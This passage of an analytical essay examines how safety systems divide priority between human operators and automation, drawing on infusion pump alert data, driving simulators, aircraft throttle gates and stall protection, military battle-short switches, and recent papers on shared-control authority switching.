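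The same study reports 425,898 "good catches", alerts after which a clinician reprogrammed the pump, and attributes 68% of them to hard limits. That share largely reflects the counting method, so it is weaker evidence for hard limits than it appears. The study counts every hard-limit alert as a catch, but counts a soft-limit alert only if the clinician did not override it. A justified dose that a hard limit blocked would therefore count as a catch.

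In *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues (2026) examined 35,738 infusions from 2023 in five intensive care units in Bogotá. The pumps blocked 5,589 attempts to exceed a hard limit. The limit for noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute. One blocked entry was for 280, which is 350 times the limit and was almost certainly a slip. Another was for 0.9, which might have been a considered decision for a patient whose blood pressure was not responding.

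Narváez-Martínez and colleagues treat the blocks as prevented errors, but their figures for the sedative midazolam suggest that some were not. They list 735 hard-limit blocks for 591 midazolam infusions, and only 17 overrides of the drug's soft limits. One infusion can cause several blocks if a nurse keeps trying, and the highest attempt, 200 milligrams an hour against a limit of 15, was probably a slip. But slips alone can't easily explain an average of more than one block per infusion. The hospital may have set the limit too low for some patients.

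### Habituation and workarounds

*Habituation* means that people respond less to a signal the more often they meet it. High override rates are often cited as proof of it. Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020) found in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* that clinicians overrode nearly 96% of more than 16,000 drug-interaction alerts. Marwitz, Giuliano and Su (2019) found in *High-alert medication administration and intravenous smart pumps* that clinicians overrode most pump alerts, whether or not the drug was among the most dangerous when given in error. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) warn in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* that too many alerts can lead physicians to override important ones too.

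These rates fit habituation, but they would also be high if most alerts had been pointless from the start. Better evidence would be the same people responding less as the alerts repeated. The Philadelphia block comes closer, because clinicians' response rate was highest in its first three months and fell steadily afterwards. Yet 194 alerts among 55 clinicians is only about 3.5 each, which seems too few to cause habituation. Clinicians may instead have learned that the pharmacy would usually approve the order. Or those who accepted the warning may have stopped ordering the combination, so that later alerts went mostly to clinicians inclined to persist. The response rate would then have fallen even though the block was still working.

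Averages can also hide where habituation is most likely. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and Walsh, 2019) reports that pumps in a newborn intensive care unit added little to the total number of alerts, but that the pump alerts clustered around particular babies and drugs, such as fentanyl and insulin. A nurse looking after one of those babies could get the same warning repeatedly in one shift.

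Warnings can still help. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, covers 69 studies, and the researchers in almost all of them reported that alerts improved prescribing. Studies that find an improvement may be more likely to be published, so the true effect is probably less favourable. People can also follow an alert when they should not. In one of the studies, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery.

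The main workaround with infusion pumps is to run them in *basic mode*, without the dose-checking software. Clinicians did this for 34% of the infusions in Bogotá but only about 4% in the Baxter data, where the figure ranged from under 1% to 27% across sets of hospital records. The Bogotá hospital was in its first year with the monitoring system, so unfamiliarity may partly explain its high figure.

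Baxter's staff found almost no relationship between how often a hospital's pumps blocked clinicians with hard limits and how often its clinicians used basic mode (correlation −0.02). This is weak evidence against the common worry that hard limits provoke workarounds. The analysis compared hospitals, not individual clinicians, so it would not detect a nurse who switched to basic mode after one frustrating block. It also covered limits that were active in only 2.5% of checked infusions, so it provides little evidence about a hard limit that blocked people every day.

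Alert rates can fall without a fall in errors. *Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors* (2017) covers 65,680 entries at five hospitals before and after they added hard upper limits for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The alert rate fell, which may have been because clinicians entered fewer excessive doses, but more use of basic mode could also explain it.

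### Drivers who disliked a correct block

The pump and prescribing data do not show whether people would accept a hard limit that never made a mistake. In the driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai published in 2007 and 2008, the computer made no mistakes, but drivers who accepted automatic emergency braking still did not fully accept a block on unsafe lane changes. Warnings prevented fewer accidents than the block because drivers sometimes disregarded them.

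The reluctance may have causes other than the dislike of being stopped that Inagaki and Sheridan suggest. Drivers can usually see the car ahead that made their own car brake, but they may not have seen the car behind when their steering stops responding, so the block seems to have no reason. If so, showing them the approaching car might reduce the reluctance without weakening the limit. Drivers are also used to real machines, which do make mistakes, so some distrust of an unexplained block is sensible even if it was misplaced in the simulator.

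Inagaki and Sheridan point out that no single alarm threshold can satisfy every driver, because drivers differ in skill and in how they see risk. A computer could measure the gap to the next car perfectly and still block a lane change that a skilled driver considered easy.

Inagaki and Sheridan propose the stiffer steering wheel as a remedy. Drivers would probably accept it more readily than the block, but it would prevent fewer accidents. Acceptance is a poor measure of safety, since the pilots in Rogers' committee preferred soft limits without finding a measured advantage. Acceptance matters mainly because people who dislike a limit may switch it off or refuse to buy a car that has it.

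### From minutes to seconds

A prescriber can usually take a few minutes over a decision, but a pilot at a protective limit may have a few seconds, and the crew at Bilbao had about five. The Philadelphia block relied on the prescriber's extra time, because overriding it took a telephone call. In a cockpit, any effort that filters out mistaken inputs has to be part of the control itself, like the rising force on a 777's column. The hospital trials give no direct evidence on how well physical force separates correct inputs from mistaken ones. The simulator experiments are closer in timing, but they tested a warning and a full block, not a stiffer wheel.

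The harm from a wrong block also depends on whether there is time to correct it. The longest delays in Philadelphia lasted three days, and the researchers could find and record them before anyone found an injury. A pilot whom a limit wrongly blocks near the ground cannot correct the result later. Designers therefore should not be reassured by the lack of detected injuries among the four patients.

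Another reason the pump override rates are a poor guide to pilots is that nurses meet soft limits every day, while most airline pilots almost never reach the edge of what their aircraft allows. People become habituated to warnings through repetition, so a pilot's first stall warning in years is more likely to startle than to seem routine. Habituation is a risk wherever false warnings are common. The engineers on the Viking Sky had stopped trusting their oil gauges for this reason.

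Training matters more when time is short. Clinicians weigh each alert for the patient concerned, but pilots usually carry out a rehearsed response, such as the gentle pull-up that US airlines once taught their Airbus pilots. How often pilots persist against a limit, and whether they are right to, may depend more on their airline's training than on their judgement at the time. Designers therefore can't measure pilots' persistence by studying prescribers.

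People sometimes give up even when they are right, and this is the Philadelphia result most likely to apply in a cockpit. Some patients got needed treatment days late, although clinicians could have telephoned the pharmacy at any time. A pilot with seconds to act, a warning sounding and an unfamiliar override is even less likely to persist. Designers who rely on an override to correct a bad limit should assume that some operators who need it will not use it.

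## Rules that divide priority between operator and designer

An operator who is right may still fail to use an override, so it matters a good deal where designers put it and what it releases. Designers can also avoid always giving the same party priority by letting priority depend on who is in danger, allowing a protection system to stop a machine but never drive it, or moving control between person and machine as the situation changes. All of these arrangements require someone to know something that may be hard to know in an emergency.

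### Overrides in the throttle and on the yoke

On many airliners with computer-controlled engines, a pilot who pushes the throttles fully forward to avoid hitting the ground gets only the thrust that the designers or the airline have allowed. On the MD-90, the pilot can push the throttles further, through a gate, and get more. Many MD-90s had engines rated at 25,000 or 28,000 pounds of thrust each, and Rogers reports that these gave over 30,000 pounds beyond the gate. The design team felt it could not justify an accident in which the aircraft hit the ground with thrust still in reserve.

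Extra thrust raises the rate of climb by V × ΔT/W, where V is the speed, ΔT the added thrust and W the weight. For an aircraft of 150,000 pounds at 150 knots, an extra 5,000 pounds from each of two engines adds about 1,000 feet per minute, or 17 feet per second. A pilot who spent five seconds finding a separate switch would lose about 85 feet of height. Pushing through the gate takes almost no extra time, because it lies at the end of a movement the pilot is already making.

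Rogers also includes simulator tests from United Airlines. In an A320 simulator, engines with about 10% more thrust cut the average height lost from 495 to 395 feet in one kind of wind shear and from 185 to 120 feet in another. In the second kind, though, the aircraft lost five knots more speed.

Beyond the gate, the MD-90's designers let the pilot exceed a limit that protects the engine from damage, but the engine computers still keep it from spinning too fast, which may prevent it from failing. The designers also had to consider what happens if one engine stops, because high thrust from the other turns the nose to one side, and at low speed the rudder may be too weak to correct it. A pilot could not work this out in an emergency, but designers can settle it beforehand, so the pilot needs to know only that the danger outside is worse than a damaged engine.

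On the Embraer EMB-145, a regional jet, pilots can override malfunctioning systems with one button on the control yoke, which disengages the stick pusher, the autopilot and the elevator trim together. On some earlier aircraft, crews could not disconnect the pusher at all and had to pull hard against it when it malfunctioned. If the Embraer's nose drops, the pilot can press the button without first working out which of the three systems is responsible. A similar button could have helped the crew of Lufthansa flight 1829, who needed 55 minutes to find the right units to switch off.

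The drawback is that the Embraer button also disables systems that are working, and if the stall is real, it removes the last protection against it. The toggle beside the captain's knee on the Canadair jet releases only the pusher, but the pilot has to know that the pusher is at fault. A first officer who is flying may also have to ask the captain to reach the toggle. If pilots used the Embraer button to disconnect the autopilot on ordinary approaches, they would disarm the pusher at low speed near the ground, unless the pusher rearmed when they released the button.

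### The battle short

A *battle short* moves the decision to an earlier, calmer moment. *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, a training text for electronics technicians, describes a switch that bypasses a computer's overtemperature interlocks so that it keeps running when too hot. Crews usually need this only in battle, and some of the computers sound a horn to warn of the heat. Warships have also had plain copper bars in place of the fuses on the motors that aim their guns, because burning out a motor may do far less harm than leaving the ship unable to return fire.

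A battle short can override some protective shutdowns and leave others active. In *TM 9-6115-669-13&P*, a military manual for a generator that powers a radar system, the mode keeps the generator running despite low oil pressure, overheating or the wrong voltage. The generator still shuts down for an overload, the wrong frequency or power flowing backwards into it. One plausible reason is that a generator with any of these last three faults may damage other equipment or supply power the radar cannot use, though the wrong voltage could do the same. A related manual, *TM 9-6115-668-13*, states that the fault indications keep working in this mode, so the crew can still see what is going wrong.

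The list includes low oil pressure, the fault that shut down the Viking Sky's engines. A battle short might have given the crew a few more minutes of power and then left them with wrecked engines off a rocky coast. The generator's designers could accept this risk because the radar needs especially reliable power only in certain operating phases. Bypassing a trip makes sense when the need will probably end before the equipment fails. The operator may be able to estimate how long the need will last, but often nobody can tell how long the equipment will keep running.

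A crew can also leave a battle short on after the battle ends. A pilot who pushes through a throttle gate will pull the throttles back once the aircraft is climbing, but a crew on a quiet watch has no similar reminder to restore a computer's interlocks. Signals from the radar system activate the mode on the radar's generator for particular phases, so someone should be less likely to leave it on.

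### Hard limits with a cut-out switch

Rogers' committee proposed combining the Airbus and Boeing designs. Hard limits would apply in normal use, so a pilot could pull fully back without fear of stalling or overstressing the aircraft. If that was not enough, an "instinctive cut-out" switch would let the pilot exceed the limits.

The combination deals well with hesitation. Take the 30° dive at 300 knots from the earlier calculation, where holding 2.5 g levels the aircraft in a little over five seconds. Suppose that the pilot pulls fully back at once, and later presses a switch that allows 3.75 g:

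| When the pilot presses the switch | Height lost (ft) | Height saved (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 380 | 300 |
| After 1 second | 480 | 200 |
| After 2 seconds | 560 | 120 |
| After 3 seconds | 620 | 60 |
| Never | 680 | 0 |

The pilot has no reason to delay the first pull, so even a late press of the switch saves some height, and a pilot who never presses it does as well as under a hard limit. The pilot must still judge whether the ground is close enough to justify risking the structure.

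Deciding which limits the switch should release is harder. In a dive, it should release only the load-factor limit. A wing can produce 3.75 g only above about 1.9 times its stalling speed in level flight. Below that speed, a pilot who had also released the stall protection could pull into a stall.

When sensors freeze, the pilot needs the opposite, because the stall protection may lower the nose, as it did on the Lufthansa flight. One switch cannot do both jobs well. Two could, but the pilot would have to identify the problem before choosing between them, and crews have often been unable to do that.

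### Accidents, habits and lost seconds

Rogers gives no figures for how often pilots operate overrides by accident or out of habit, so designers must weigh these risks without much evidence. A cover over a switch prevents accidental use but takes time to lift. Ground proximity warnings come between 5 and 60 seconds before impact, depending on the system. A pilot with a full minute could reach even a guarded overhead switch like the one on the 777. If the warning comes only five seconds before impact, the pilot spends much of that time noticing it and deciding what to do, so only an override built into the main controls is likely to help.

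Designers should guard an override according to the harm it would do if someone used it by mistake. A startled pilot may slam the throttles through a gate without noticing it, but this usually just wears the engine. Accidentally removing stall protection during an approach could kill everyone on board. An easy override is therefore more suitable for a limit that protects equipment than for one that keeps the aircraft flying.

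Routine use is a different problem, because each use may seem justified. A pilot might push through the gate on a hot day to climb a little faster, and then do so on every hot day. Nurses who override more than 90% of soft dose alerts show how routine overrides can become. Designers can discourage this by requiring extra effort before an override, as the Philadelphia hospitals did by requiring a call to the pharmacy, but a pilot has no time for such a step.

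A rule could instead require the operator to account for an override afterwards. The system could record each override, and the airline could require an engine inspection and a written explanation. US nuclear plants already have to report an emergency departure from their licence within an hour. Reporting afterwards takes no time during the emergency, but an operator who expects blame may hold back even when an override would be right. An airline can reduce that fear by not punishing reasonable mistakes, though it still has to treat habitual overrides as a fault.

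### Priority according to who is in danger

A general-purpose override gives the operator the same power whether a mistake would hurt the operator or a stranger. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, propose a rule that separates these cases for autonomous machines that can refuse a command and must give reasons for refusing. If the command is unsafe for the user, the user may overrule the refusal. If it is unsafe for the surroundings, such as workers near an industrial robot, the user may not, because those people cannot consent to the risk. If it would damage only the machine, the user may overrule the refusal in an emergency. The user must have the authority to do so and must accept liability for the result.

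Slavkovik and colleagues wrote a position paper and tested nothing. Some of the paper's examples also appear to conflict with its rule. In one, a blind person tells a robot guide dog to cross at a green light while a driver is running the red. Slavkovik and colleagues write that the person should have no choice, because obeying would cause direct, serious harm. But the danger is to the user, and their table says the user may overrule the machine. The two positions are consistent if users must know the risk before they can overrule the machine, since a person who does not know about the car has not accepted the danger. The machine would then have to explain its reason before accepting the user's decision, which takes time.

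In another example, a surgeon insists on a risky approach that a medical robot refuses to carry out. Slavkovik and colleagues treat this as danger to the user, but the person at risk is the patient. Infusion pumps raise the same difficulty because the nurse enters the dose and the patient receives it. A strict reading would therefore make every dose limit hard, including one that blocks an unusually large dose the patient needs and has agreed to.

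On an airliner, one action can fall into all three categories. Pulling 3.5 g to clear a hill endangers the pilot, the passengers and the aircraft, so the table gives three answers: the pilot may overrule the limit, may not, and may in an emergency. Slavkovik and colleagues accept that a machine must weigh such dangers according to context, but do not say how. If the strictest answer applies, the pilot can never exceed a limit that protects the passengers. The rule is then the same as the designer-first rule except for limits that protect only equipment, where it would allow the MD-90's throttle gate.

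That result is unreasonable because refusing the pilot's command can also endanger the passengers. If the aircraft hits the hill, they will die because of a limit that could not be overridden, though it was made that way to protect them. The refusal at Bilbao also put passengers in danger. A workable version of the rule has to count the danger to others from refusing as well as from complying. Someone must then judge which danger is greater, which is the comparison of harms the rule was meant to avoid.

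A ban on endangering others still has some value where the operator's interests conflict with other people's. A driver might swerve onto a pavement to avoid a collision, shifting the risk to pedestrians. Slavkovik and colleagues rightly warn that an operator may use an override for self-protection at the expense of others. A pilot has much less opportunity to do this, because the pilot and passengers will usually survive or die together. The ban is therefore more useful in a car than in a cockpit, even though the pilot has more lives to protect.

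Accepting liability adds little in either case. US law already makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, and a driver who has accepted liability can still injure a pedestrian. Liability affects who pays and may make people more careful when they have time to think about it, but it does not help a pilot see the hill or judge the state of the wing.

### Authority to stop but never to steer

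False data on the Qantas A330 was dangerous because the computers could move the aircraft as well as refuse a command. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the protection system authority in only one direction. Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, describe an experimental wheelchair that a caregiver can drive over the internet. Four sources of control have a fixed order of priority:

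1. An emergency stop button that the occupant or an attendant can press.
2. An on-board safety monitor that may stop the chair.
3. The occupant's joystick.
4. The remote driver's commands.

The monitor may brake and alert the remote driver, but it can never start the chair, resume its motion or steer. A false reading could therefore strand the occupant but not drive them into a wall. The monitor should act when a laser scanner detects an obstacle within 50 centimetres in the direction of travel.

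There is good reason for the chair's automatic protection to outrank the remote driver. Chandra and colleagues observed delays of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 seconds in the video and 0.2 to 0.35 seconds in the commands. At the intended top speed of 2 kilometres per hour, the chair would travel between 33 and 53 centimetres during the combined delay, not counting the driver's reaction time. A remote driver who first noticed an obstacle half a metre away would often hit it.

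The case for letting the monitor overrule the occupant is weaker. A person who wants to sit at a table has to come within 50 centimetres of it, and the monitor would apparently treat the table as an obstacle. Some of the intended users have severe visual impairments and might depend on the scanner, but a user who can see usually knows more about the table than the scanner does. Under the rule that Slavkovik and colleagues propose, that user could overrule a stop that protected nobody else, but the wheelchair's joystick cannot override the monitor.

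The prototype cannot yet show how often this would matter, because it is a small chassis with hobby motors and most of its fault responses exist only as specifications. In one sensor test, a check for nearby objects triggered in all 1,878 scans with a target present and in all 147 without one, because walls and furniture were also in range. The scanner covers a single horizontal slice of the room, so it misses steps down and overhanging objects. Allowing the system only to stop the chair limits the harm from a false alarm, but does not protect the user from a kerb that the scanner fails to detect.

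Stopping is also sometimes the more dangerous choice. If a pedestrian stepped in front of the wheelchair halfway across a road, the monitor could hold it in the path of traffic. The Viking Sky's engine shutdown protected the engines but left the ship drifting towards the rocks. A pump that stops delivering a drug may endanger a patient whose blood pressure depends on it. Stopping is usually safer for a reactor, where dropping the control rods is nearly always right, but the reactor still needs cooling afterwards, and at Chernobyl the rods made matters worse.

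An aircraft in flight has no stopped state. The nearest equivalent would be a stall protection that could block the crew from raising the nose but could never lower it. That would probably have prevented the dives on the Qantas and Lufthansa flights. However, an aircraft that is losing speed while holding its height needs an ever larger angle of attack, and under this protection it would eventually sink with its angle of attack still growing. The crew would then have to lower the nose, but the protection exists partly for crews who have not noticed the need. One-way authority works when designers can identify an action that is safe in almost every situation, and they are best placed to have that kind of general knowledge.

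### A threshold for handing over control

Where no single action is reliably safe, designers can let priority change with the situation. Airbus did this in a simple way after Bilbao by making the A320's stall protection easier to release below 200 feet. In Inagaki's take-off model, the pilot decides at low speed and the computer decides near V1. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, try to calculate when switching priority is worthwhile.

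Suppose the automation is in control. Their calculation uses four quantities:

- Δ is the expected extra cost, from now on, of leaving the automation in control instead of the person.
- p is the chance that the person will actually take control without the automation's cooperation.
- h is the cost of taking over for the person, such as the attention it demands.
- a is the cost to the automation of offering control.

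If the person tries to take over alone, the team pays h and avoids Δ with probability p. The attempt is worthwhile if pΔ is greater than h. If the automation offers control at the same time, the transfer is certain. This avoids a further (1 − p)Δ on average but costs an extra a. Taking over alone is therefore the best choice only when

h/p < Δ < a/(1 − p)

Taking over alone can be the best choice only if p is greater than h/(h + a). With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, as in the paper's example, the threshold is 0.6. A person with p = 0.7 should take over alone when Δ is between about 0.43 and 0.67. Below that range the automation should keep control, and above it the two should arrange a handover. For a person with p = 0.3, taking over alone is never the best choice.

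The threshold depends on p, the probability that the person will act, not the probability that the person is right. A confused pilot who always seizes control has a high p. Only Δ reflects who would do better, and the model assumes that the person and the automation share a goal and agree on the costs. If the automation has no information about a hill, its estimate of Δ will omit the hill. The method can help a team that agrees about the stakes decide when a transfer of control is worthwhile, but it does not settle a disagreement about what the situation is.

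Banik and Hovakimyan give explicit switching conditions for linear systems with quadratic costs, where doubling an error quadruples its cost. They tested these conditions only in simulation, on a small drone that moves up and down, with a simulated person whose p followed a schedule they had written. Their method had an average cost of 40.5, against 43.2 for leaving the simulated person in control and 45.6 for leaving the automation in control. These are reductions of 6% and 11%, although they claim 35% and 47% in the paper's conclusion. A simpler method, which called in the person whenever the drone was far from its target, had a cost of 55.3, worse than never switching.

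Each simulated flight lasted three seconds, and control changed hands 1.8 times on average. A person could hardly take in the situation that often, let alone fly well between changes. The penalty h is supposed to represent this burden, but nobody measured it on people.

### Limits that a fault can move

A system that adjusts priority automatically can adjust it in the wrong direction. Suppose the pilot's workload determines how much the automation may help. Faulty automation changes that workload, so it also changes the measurement meant to restrain it. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) show a simulated case in which the permitted range of workload shifts along with the fault, and the system keeps accepting bad commands. Something similar can happen when frozen angle-of-attack sensors make an Airbus lower its nose.

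Their remedy is to also calculate how the aircraft would behave if the pilot flew it alone. This baseline starts from the aircraft's actual state when the automation engages and excludes everything the automation does afterwards. A filter then changes the automation's commands as little as possible to keep the pilot's workload and the aircraft's motion within limits around the baseline. The pilot's own commands pass through unchanged. Reducing the assistance to zero always satisfies the limits, so the filter always has an acceptable command available.

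Uzun and Yildiz prove that an aircraft that starts within these limits stays within them if simple linear equations describe both the aircraft and a well-trained pilot. They then simulated an F-16 following a changing pitch target while the automation drifted, froze, reversed its commands or amplified them 35-fold. Without the filter, these faults made the tracking error 8% to 77% larger than for the pilot alone. With it, the error ranged from 13% smaller to 11% larger. The filter also reduced the benefit of working automation, which cut the error by 30% without the filter but by only 13% with it.

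No human pilots took part, and the baseline is only as good as its model of the pilot. The captain of China Airlines flight 006 was disoriented, and a filter that kept helpful automation close to what he would have done alone could have made that automation useless. The equations also leave out gusts. In rough air the real aircraft would move away from the baseline even if the automation was working properly, and the filter might cut off its assistance. The arrangement suits a designer who trusts the pilot more than the automation. Uzun and Yildiz cite the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of the danger it addresses. On that aircraft, automation with fixed authority and faulty sensor data intervened repeatedly, with catastrophic consequences.

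### Keeping track of who has control

The more often priority changes, the harder it is for operators to know what their own commands will do. O'Hara and Higgins reviewed experiments with automation that takes on more or less of the work during use. Changes that users had not requested could disorient or distract them, and in one study this harmed performance when they were already busy. Studies of flight management computers suggest that pilots find it hard to understand which tasks are theirs when a system has too many configurations.

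People generally prefer to command the change themselves. In one study that O'Hara and Higgins describe, doing so improved performance and confidence compared with automatic changes, but increased the workload. People may also need help most when they are too busy to request it. Another experiment, with a simulated robot arm, allowed both kinds of change and let operators override the automatic ones. This combination generally gave better performance and a lower workload than either kind alone. Most participants in these experiments were students doing simulated tasks, so the results may not hold for trained crews in real danger.

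Switching a task between automatic and manual control can also keep operators alert. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people monitor simulated aircraft engines, a task that was usually automatic. After a period of doing it by hand, participants were about 66% better at noticing when the automation failed. O'Hara and Higgins found no other study that tested this directly. If the effect is real, it is a reason to schedule some manual work in quiet periods, which does not require changing control during an emergency.

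Automatic changes can also pass control back and forth repeatedly when a measurement hovers near the threshold. Designers can prevent this by making the system wait until the new condition has lasted for a set time, and a display can show who has control. But waiting also delays changes that are needed. A one-second wait would have used up about a fifth of the time that the Bilbao crew had left when their aircraft passed through 100 feet.
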